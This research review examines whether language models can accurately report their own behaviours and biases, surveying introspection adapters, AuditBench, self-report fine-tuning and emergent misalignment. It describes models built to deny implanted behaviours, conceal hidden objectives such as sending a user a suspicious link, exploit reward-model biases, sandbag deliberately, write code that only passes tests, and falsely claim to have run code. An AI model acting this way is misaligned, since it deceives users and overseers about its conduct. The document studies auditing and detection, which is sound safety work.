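In comparisons of auditing tools, an AI agent questions each model with the help of one tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behavior is right. Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59% with their adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has the model continue raw text outside the chat format.

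The 59% success rate also doesn't measure the accuracy of the self-reports, because the agent can watch how a model behaves. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, since habits such as flattery are visible in normal answers. Without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but that standard is easy to meet when an auditor asks many questions.

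AuditBench mainly tests whether an adapter can overcome a denial. Many of its models could describe their behavior before they learned to deny it, so the adapter had knowledge to recover. Blandfort and Pawar's list experiment suggested that models lack knowledge of their native tendencies, and an adapter that removes denials would not supply it.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) separates honesty from self-knowledge even more clearly. The researchers used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In each conversation, the assistant answers a factual question, wrongly in half of the cases, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt and orders to keep it secret. In one task, the model tutors a user while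 trying to send them a suspicious link.

Afterward, they asked the model whether it had hidden goals and computed an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a model's admissions that were true, and recall is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admitted one. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted anything and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored .98. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

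Training the model to admit factual errors made it much more willing to admit secret objectives, but it could read those objectives in its prompt. It also admitted them whether or not it had carried them out, so its answers described its instructions rather than its behavior. A model's native biases aren't written in any prompt, so this kind of training could help if a model knows about a bias and denies it, but probably not if the model doesn't know about it. The method was also less effective on questions about causing harm. The researchers suspect that post-training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful, which would also be an obstacle to getting them to report native biases.

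### Many behaviors and one hidden goal

Several of a model's native tendencies may share a cause. For example, a model might flatter users, pad its answers and add needless disclaimers because raters rewarded all three. Researchers imitated this situation with a model called the "reward-model sycophant". They taught it to exploit dozens of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so.

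Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to this model and asked it 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of 52 behaviors, compared with two without the adapter. One of the 16 was a behavior the researchers had never directly trained, so it is somewhat more like a native disposition.

The model never reported that it was trying to score well with a reward model. The adapter had learned to report one behavior per model, so it wasn't trained to find what several behaviors had in common. An auditor could still use the list of reported behaviors but would have to work out their cause. The count of 16 leaves out any false admissions, so it measures how much the model disclosed but not how far an auditor could trust its reports.

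### A behavior that was there before the adapter

In the tests so far, the fine-tuned model had a behavior that the original model lacked, and the adapter was trained to describe such differences. A native disposition is present in the original model and every copy, so an adapter could easily learn to treat it as normal and leave it out of its descriptions.

Shenoy and colleagues tested this by replacing the original model with an AuditBench model, which already had an implanted behavior. They fine-tuned copies of it to play harmful roles or to misbehave after a trigger, and trained a new adapter to report only these added behaviors. Every copy also had the AuditBench behavior, but none of the correct answers in the adapter's training mentioned it. They then attached the adapter to the AuditBench model itself and asked about its behavior.

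The experiment used two AuditBench models. One gave uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The other responded to impossible programming problems by writing code that only matched the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. Both models had learned their behaviors from chats, and these behaviors were unlike those in the adapter's training. Without an adapter, neither model described its behavior, even under adversarial questioning.

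For comparison, the researchers also tested the usual order, in which a model acquires the behavior only after the adapter's training. These are the shares of answers that described the behavior:

| Situation | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 0% |
| Behavior already in the starting model | 8–10% |
| Behavior added after the adapter's training | 22–26% |

The adapter succeeded less than half as often when the behavior was there from the start, but it still sometimes succeeded. That is surprising, because its training examples could have taught it to omit the behavior: copy after copy had it, yet the right answer was always something else. Of all the experiments with implanted behaviors, this one comes closest to testing whether training on instilled dispositions improves reports of native ones, and the result weakly suggests that it does.

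However, the behavior was native only relative to the adapter. Researchers had chosen it and fine-tuned it into Llama shortly before, which probably made it easier to report than a real native disposition. AuditBench's chat-trained models were fine-tuned on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated a single behavior. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), such concentrated training leaves stronger traces in a model's activations than realistic post-training does, and researchers can detect them even when the model reads unrelated text. An adapter may detect such a trace but miss a preference that formed gradually from millions of varied examples.

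The two models had also learned to deny their behavior. If they could describe it before then, as many AuditBench models could, the adapter may have restored a lost ability instead of creating a new one. The adapter would have to create that ability in a model that had never been able to describe its hiring bias.

The behaviors were also easy to put into words. A model can describe one in a single sentence, such as "I write code that only matches the tests", whereas an auditor needs to know how often a model abandons correct answers about law, or how many percentage points a name adds to an applicant's chances. The grading was also lenient. For a model that gives overly long answers, the grader's instructions accept "I have issues with response length" as correct, though it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. A report of a native bias that got the topic right but not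 the direction would be nearly useless.

The comparison with 0% is also somewhat generous, because the 0% was measured without any adapter. A stricter comparison would attach a similar adapter to a model that lacks the behavior and count how often it claims to have it. Such false claims are probably rare for a behavior as specific as favoring Anthropic researchers, so they are unlikely to explain the whole result. They would be a much bigger problem for common faults such as flattery.

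### Invented reports on the ordinary model

The next step is to attach an adapter to the original model, with nothing implanted. Shenoy and colleagues report success in their conference abstract, but in the longer version they claim only "some generalization" to the original model. They also list a serious limitation, which is that adapters often invent behaviors based on their training examples. This happens especially on the original model, where many of the reports are invented.

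This limits what an auditor could learn from such reports. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions and nine answers describe a real behavior, which is about the rate in the previous experiment. If the other 91 answers mention dozens of different behaviors, the real one may still be the most common. But if 20 of them report that the model downplays medical emergencies, a common false report from these adapters, the auditor will investigate that first.

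The training examples can also determine the details that a model reports. Britain's AI Security Institute built two models that deliberately underperform, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter, the models reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. But the details were mostly wrong, because the models typically reported needing a password to answer well, as in the adapter's training examples.

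An adapter's training also affects which behaviors it fails to report. When the researchers included copies with helpful roles in the training, the adapter's success rate on AuditBench's more harmful behaviors fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful.

Auditors may be able to filter out some invented behaviors by asking about one behavior at a time. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained an adapter to answer whether a model had a particular behavior, and it was right more than 90% of the time. But they could check its answers only because they had implanted the behaviors themselves. For the ordinary model, someone would have to measure each reported behavior to check the report.

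### Side effects that nobody planned

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026) studies changes that the researchers had not chosen, in 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had fine-tuned and shared online. Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, such as customer support, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests, and its developer may not notice.

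The researchers gave each original and fine-tuned model 1,523 harmful prompts on 13 topics, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help. The shift on a topic is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's. The researchers counted shifts smaller than 0.08 in either direction as no change.

They then trained adapters to report these measured shifts on nine topics, and tested them on new models and new topics. Besides an ordinary introspection adapter, they tried a "delta-aware" one, which receives the changes that fine-tuning made as a separate input. The table shows how often each method correctly identified a model as safer, riskier or unchanged:

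| Method | Qwen, new models | Gemma, new models | Qwen, new models and topics | Gemma, new models and topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned model without an adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
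| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Training helped a lot, but on new models and topics the ordinary adapter was no better than always giving the most common answer. The delta-aware adapter beat that baseline by about 8 points on Qwen and 1 point on Gemma.

The classifier is an important comparison because it uses a model's activations from outside, without any verbal report. It did about as well as the ordinary adapter and had the best average score of all the methods on new topics for familiar models. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for self-report, though an adapter can also describe a change in words.

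These shifts resemble native dispositions in that researchers had to measure them to know what they were. But each was a recent change from a known model, and the adapters learned to report that change rather than the model's overall behavior. For a native disposition, there is no earlier model to compare with. Some people who shared the models may also have weakened the refusals on purpose.

### When harmful models call themselves harmful

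A more dramatic side effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, behaves harmfully on unrelated topics. Researchers now cause it deliberately, but most of the resulting behavior doesn't appear in the training examples, so the model can't report that behavior just by describing those examples.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect with a second round of fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful, without seeing any of their own answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most misaligned, the average self-rating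 rose from .04 to .53 after the first round and fell to .19 after the second. Across the 15 model versions, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79.

That is far better than most results for native dispositions, but it reflects large changes that training made on purpose. The self-ratings were less trustworthy after the repair. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from .62 to .14, while measured harmfulness fell only from .71 to .43, still far above the average of .07 before the first fine-tuning.

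Self-ratings also depend on which examples caused the misalignment. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of harmful examples. They showed each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. They also counted how many of 350 prompts produced at least one harmful response in ten attempts:

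| Training examples | Chose the misaligned description | Prompts with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned on other questions (.28 to .41, compared with .04 for the original), so the training had slightly affected their self-descriptions. But they also disowned their harmful answers. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own responses next to an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if that response was harmless and 14% of the time if that response was harmful.

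Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate reports don't require self-knowledge. Fine-tuning on bad advice may lead a model to play a malicious character, and such a character would call itself malicious. The report is then correct because the same character produces both the advice and the self-description. This resembles the explanation for the risk-seeking models. Such a mechanism would help a model report its native dispositions only where a broad character trait drives the behavior, which seems unlikely for a preference such as favoring formally written loan applications.

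### Implanting a behavior more realistically

Researchers could make implanted behaviors more like native ones by changing how they implant them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given quirk about equally often, but tools that read the models' activations still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others.

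One method built the quirk into a model's ordinary post-training data instead of adding it afterward. For the Italian food quirk, for example, the researchers rewrote part of the original data. This often made the quirk harder to detect. Quirks that a model acquired by training on another model's answers were usually even harder to detect. These experiments did not test self-reports, but an introspection adapter has to work with the same activations, so its success may also depend on how the researchers implanted the behavior.

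Concentrated fine-tuning can also damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers should check whether the model shows the behavior, whether it keeps its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and activations still look natural. The models in one earlier collection had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. A failed self-report from such a model is weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

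They also tested a simple way to limit the damage, which is to move the fine-tuned weights partway back toward the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

They applied this to a model with an implanted tendency to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8, the bias appeared about as often as at full strength, while the model's medical accuracy and reasoning had moved closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as successfully implanted. The researchers caution that their checks are only proxies for realism.

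Researchers have not yet agreed on how to make implanted behaviors realistic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible to weaken the traces. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that mixing in ordinary chats made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, and they advise against it unless there is another reason to do it.

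A more realistic test of transfer would build a randomly chosen preference into the ordinary post-training of an open model, then train the model to report other preferences and ask it about the first. A second model with the opposite preference would show whether the reports follow the behavior or common sense. Szablewski and colleagues have shown that the first step, building in the preference, is possible, but their models have only about 1 billion weights. Since only the largest of Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen3 models began to report random preferences accurately, the experiment would probably need a much larger model.

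## Does training a model on its own measured behavior work better?

Instead of relying on transfer from instilled preferences, researchers can measure a model's native behavior and train the model to report the results. A developer who finds that a model gives in to 60% of objections about law could fine-tune it to report "60%", and do the same for hundreds of other measured rates. This approach still requires some transfer. The developer already knows the measured rates, so the training is useful only if it also improves the model's reports about behavior that nobody has measured.

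### Predicting one's own next answer

Much of this work builds on *Looking Inward*, in which Binder and colleagues asked models about the answers they would give to various prompts. For example, one prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country. Rather than name the country, the model had to give the second character of the answer it would have given. If it would have said "Togo", the correct reply is "o". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

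The researchers ran each model on the original prompts to find the correct replies. They then fine-tuned the model on 30,000 examples and tested it on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained each model to predict another model's answers. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, did so 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples probably wouldn't have helped GPT-4o, since its accuracy on Llama barely improved after the first 10,000.

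In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions about its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. No training example had described the new behavior, so the model wasn't just repeating facts it had learned about itself.

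The advantage disappeared on questions closer to a disposition. The researchers trained Llama to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict their own long answers. For example, they predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write no better than if they had always guessed the most common result. This fits the idea that a model predicts its behavior by simulating its answer internally, which it may be able to do for one word but not for a whole review.

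### Better predictions, unchanged self-descriptions

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this training on models from four families. They then asked the models the broader questions from their evaluations, such as how often they would give in on questions about law. The table shows accuracy on single answers and the average correlation between self-reports and measured behavior:

| Model | Single answers, before | Single answers, after | Self-reports, before | Self-reports, after |
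|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | .18 | .19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | .13 | .20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | .03 | −.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | .02 | .04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43%. All four models became much better than that at predicting single answers, but their descriptions of their general tendencies hardly changed. The correlations cover only a few evaluations for each model, so they can't be compared directly with the average of .04 for untrained models in the main study. But they show that a developer can't use a model's success at predicting single answers as evidence that it knows its dispositions.

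Blandfort and Pawar also trained directly on general tendencies. They used a large collection of yes-or-no questions about a model's attitudes and behavior, sorted into 151 categories. In each training example, they showed the model several related questions, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes", and gave its measured rate as the correct reply.

They scored the models on their "acquiescence gap", which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". For example, if a model endorses a behavior 70% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 45% of the time when it means answering "no", its gap is 25 percentage points. They chose this measure because models' gaps are barely correlated with one another, so a model can't do well by describing AI assistants in general.

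### The moving target

Fine-tuning a model to describe its behavior also changes the weights that produce the behavior. A model might learn to report that it says "yes" 30% of the time, but start saying it 45% of the time because of the training. Its report would then be accurate only for the model before training. Researchers therefore have to measure the behavior again after training.

Blandfort and Pawar did this for 40 categories that the training had left out. These are the correlations between predicted and measured gaps, with the average change in the gap in the last column:

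| Model | Before training | After, against new behavior | After, against old behavior | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | 4 points |

The problem is clearest in Qwen, whose reports had a correlation of .95 with the training data but .85 with its current behavior, so checking them against the training data would have overstated their accuracy. Llama's reports seem to have changed with its behavior, since they matched its new behavior much better than its old behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also describe the trained Llama as partly reporting on the model it used to be, but their figures suggest otherwise.

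All four models improved considerably at reporting a native tendency, even in new categories. But the evidence covers only one tendency, measured with one kind of question.

### The gains that remained

Training can also make a model's behavior more typical, and therefore easier to predict from the behavior of other models. After the training on yes-rates, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior on the demographic-bias evaluation rose from 0 to .41. The correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by .12. Blandfort and Pawar subtract this from the improvement, which leaves about .29 that is specific to Gemma's self-reports.

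The same calculation gives .14 for DeepSeek, .09 for Llama and .07 for Qwen, but only Gemma's gain is clear. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only .04, and the rest of its .14 comes from the other models' average becoming a worse predictor. Llama's and Qwen's measurements on this evaluation were too noisy to pass the researchers' reliability filter.

A second version of the training asked models how far they differ from a typical model, so the correct answer reflected only what was specific to each model. Gemma's gain on demographic bias rose to .40. DeepSeek did not improve on demographic bias but gained .15 on sycophancy. Training Llama on single answers produced almost no gain on demographic bias after the researchers subtracted the increase in predictability.

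Even Gemma did not become better at describing itself in general. After training on yes-rates, the correlation for its self-reports about sycophancy fell from −.11 to −.34, and its average correlation across the evaluations rose only from .03 to .07.

### Why gains might stay at the level trained

Training on single answers improved predictions of single answers, and training on rates improved some reports of rates, but neither consistently improved the other kind of prediction. The gains were also mostly limited to the behaviors covered in training. Blandfort and Pawar call this pattern "grain-locking".

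They explain this with their earlier suggestion that a model's internal activity contains its next answer but not how often it behaves a certain way across thousands of situations. If so, fine-tuning can only teach the model a rate as a fact, such as "I say yes to 83% of questions like these", and that fact would not help it report a different behavior.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and one of their results fits it poorly. The models predicted their gaps well in categories they weren't trained on, so they can't simply have memorized a fact for each category, though they may have extrapolated from similar categories.

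Researchers could test the hypothesis by training a simple classifier to predict a model's rates from its activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information and the model is failing to put it into words. Researchers could also compare two ways of asking the model about the same set of questions. The model could see all the questions at once and estimate an overall rate, or it could predict its answer to each one for the researchers to average. If combining many answers is the difficult part, the second method should work better.

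### Training on nine kinds of questions

The gains may have been narrow because the training was narrow too. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used nine kinds of questions. In some, the model had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, how often the answer would change, how likely it was to be correct, or which of three edits would have the largest effect. In others, it had to predict its full output or write an edit that would change its answer.

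Raw scores on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score .95 by always predicting "no change". The researchers therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual example:

skill = model's score − simple rule's score

The model that always predicts "no change" has a skill of .95 − .95 = 0.

Even strong models made clear mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would call one of Python's common built-in functions, because using `max()` is the standard approach. Only one of its five solutions did. Five samples give a rough estimate, but if the true rate were 92%, a result this low would occur about 0.02% of the time. The model seems to have described how programmers usually solve the problem instead of how it solves the problem itself.

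Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for predictions that matched their measured behavior. Training on a mixture of tasks improved all three models' overall skill at these predictions. Training on one task often helped with others, but how much it helped depended heavily on the task. Gains from ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers did not transfer reliably to other tasks. That may partly explain the narrow gains in Blandfort and Pawar's study, which used this method.

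The researchers also trained models to predict scores for their own behavior in long conversations with a simulated user. This training reduced Qwen's skill on the original tasks but improved that of the other two models.

Changes in the models' behavior during training caused little trouble here. For most tasks, the correct answers came from the model before training. Updating these answers during training did not significantly improve the results. The researchers trained only small adapters, which probably left most of the models' behavior intact.

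However, the models did not consistently predict their own behavior better than other models did. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, even though both had trained on it. The researchers did find an advantage for self-prediction when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B on one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behavior is its own.

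All nine tasks also concern particular prompts. In some, the answer is a rate, but that rate is how often a model does something when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. These experiments therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning would help a model describe its tendencies across many situations.

### Learning from edits to real prompts

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behavior in real conversations. Its method, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. Another model picks out a surprising behavior, and an AI agent then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause.

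In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names evidently caused it.

Each investigation supplies questions with known answers. The correct answer to "would this edit change your behavior?" is yes if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. The researchers discard cases in between. Even when the answer is no, an effect would have seemed plausible, because the agent thought the edit promising enough to test.

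The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer these questions. Both improved on new conversations, on prompts from a different source, and on a test in which a hint suggests an answer and the model must say whether removing the hint would change its response. The training had not targeted hints, so the improvement transferred more broadly than earlier studies had found. Karvonen and colleagues cite one method, by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

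A yes-or-no answer is of limited use, since anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. An auditor would rather ask why the model did something and learn of a cause nobody had suspected. The team also trained models to give such explanations, but the results were weaker. On the hint test, the larger model's explanations improved from .59 to .68, where .50 is chance, but no other combination of model and test improved notably. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weaker ones did better than without them and the stronger ones did worse.

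The yes-or-no predictions did not depend on self-knowledge either. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen did, and Qwen learned to predict Llama's as well as Llama did. Both were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversations without any special training, so the training seems to have taught them what another capable model could already infer.

### When models explain themselves better than others can

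Other experiments found a clear own-model advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested three kinds of explanations. In one, the model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and must predict what it would answer without the hint. Another asks how its output would change if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different input. The table shows how often each explainer described Qwen3-8B's behavior exactly:

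| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

For the third kind, the explainer received an internal pattern from Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe which inputs activate it. The trained Llama did better than Qwen and learned from far fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores.

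However, an earlier release, Llama-3-8B, explained these patterns about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B was no better and on some tests much worse. The researchers suggest that the advantage depends on how closely the explainer's activations resemble those of the model it explains. A closely related model may therefore have the same advantage, which makes the advantage less like people's private self-knowledge.

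The study also scores explanations against the behavior of an untrained copy of the model, so the behavior being explained doesn't change during training. Strictly speaking, the trained model is explaining how it behaved before training.

Guo and colleagues studied what happens to the model's current behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a hint, using correct explanations from the original model. At the same time, they penalized the model for changing its behavior:

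loss = explanation error + λ × change in behavior

With λ set to 1, the behavior still changed somewhat. When this made the old explanation wrong, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals. With λ set to 0, the behavior changed much more and the explanations matched the old behavior better.

So training a model on fixed answers does not necessarily make it describe how it behaved before training. The same may have happened with Blandfort and Pawar's Llama, although they did not penalize changes in behavior and trained it on rates instead of single answers.

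Guo and colleagues also checked whether the new behavior was just easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on correct explanations of the changed model's behavior. The copy explained that behavior correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself.

The researchers also found evidence of a link inside the model. They replaced activations at many points in the network and measured the effect of each replacement on the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at .89 in the trained model and .20 in the original. The trained model had apparently learned to use some of the same internal information for both.

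They can only partly explain when this happens. In one experiment, the effect appeared only when the training explanations agreed with the model's current behavior at least 70% of the time. In another, it appeared even with explanations of Llama's behavior, which matched Qwen's behavior in only 53% of cases, though the accuracy of Qwen's self-explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Each model was trained on only one kind of task, so the experiments do not show whether learning to explain the effect of hints would help a model explain its refusals.

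### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a larger own-model advantage on a more practical task. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, called the observer, which uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. They trained the observer to describe the assistant accurately while training the assistant to keep imitating its original behavior, which limits the moving-target problem.

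They tested whether the observer could detect sycophancy, lies and other misbehavior in conversations. In one example, the assistant claims to have run some code and repeats the claim when the user asks about it. The observer correctly reports that the assistant never ran the code.

They scored each method by its AUROC. If we take one conversation with the misbehavior and one without, this is the probability that the method gives the first a higher score. Guessing gives .5. These are the averages over five tests:

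| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | .907 |
| Same training given to the assistant | .877 |
| Untrained outside model reading the conversation | .828 |
| Follow-up question to the untrained assistant | .776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | .684 and .647 |

The observer scored more than .2 higher than the two larger models trained on the same examples. But those two models also did much worse than an outside model that wasn't trained on the examples. They may have been poorly suited to the task, or the training may have harmed them, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of sharing the assistant's weights. The observer led the untrained model by .08, and that lead disappeared when both could reason before answering (.823 and .822).

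The researchers acknowledge that the observer may have learned to model the assistant's behavior without access to its internal states. They tested only one model, and one of the five tests had just 40 examples.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the predicted behavior. Own-model advantages appeared when the behavior was a single word, a multiple-choice letter or a short verdict, which a model might compute internally before it replies. In the CHIVE study, a model had to predict how an edit would affect 30 full responses. The observer also dealt with long conversations, but they had already happened and it could read them.

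This does not explain the conflicting results on hints. Binder and colleagues found no advantage there, while *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found a gap of 25 percentage points. That study required the model to name its new answer, which favors a model that can compute it. But Qwen still outscored Llama, 87.0 to 70.5, on whether the answer would change at all. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage with the same two models on questions about real conversations, and do not know why their result differs.

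Even without training, models may have some advantage in explaining their own behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's ordinary explanations help other models predict its behavior. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of the models could draw on their private reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also showed an advantage.

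These positive results show that a model can have an advantage in explaining a particular answer or conversation, but none of them concerns a general tendency. Blandfort and Pawar found gains on demographic bias, which are closer to what an auditor needs, but only Gemma's gain was clear.

### Cost and coverage

Instilled dispositions provide correct answers almost for free, and 50 of them were enough for Plunkett and colleagues to improve their models' reports.

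The cost of native examples depends on the question. Binder and colleagues needed only one short response to determine each correct answer. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model as the investigator and yields up to four yes-or-no questions, so 4,000 questions would cost at least $1,000 to $2,000. A cheaper investigator cuts the cost by more than 90%, and the answers remain valid because they come from running the edited prompts.

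Measuring rates takes many more model responses. If measuring one hiring or loan bias takes 2,500 pairs of applications, 100 training examples would require 500,000 decisions. Researchers might also have to repeat the measurements for each new model, though Guo and colleagues' experiment with Llama's explanations suggests that they could reuse some examples from a similar model.

Native behavior also limits what the training can cover. Guo and colleagues point out that a model that nearly always refuses harmful requests provides almost no examples of anything else, so it can learn to give the same report every time. The same would apply to blackmail, which several of the strongest models never attempted in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. By contrast, researchers can instill rare behaviors as often as they like, and can choose them at random so the model can't guess them.

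The observer study is one of the few to compare the two sources. Half of the observer's first round of training used questions about the assistant's ordinary behavior, and the other half used traits that the researchers assigned in a hidden system prompt, such as talking like a pirate. Training on ordinary behavior alone gave an AUROC of .878, training on assigned traits alone gave .890, and an equal mixture gave .904.

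Training on assigned traits therefore worked at least as well as training on native behavior for detecting misbehavior that nobody had instilled. However, the observer could read each conversation during both trait training and testing, so it may mainly have learned to interpret conversations. Researchers could compare the two sources for dispositions by training one copy of a model on instilled preferences and another on an equal number of measured rates of native behavior, then asking both about biases that neither was trained on, with no conversation to read.
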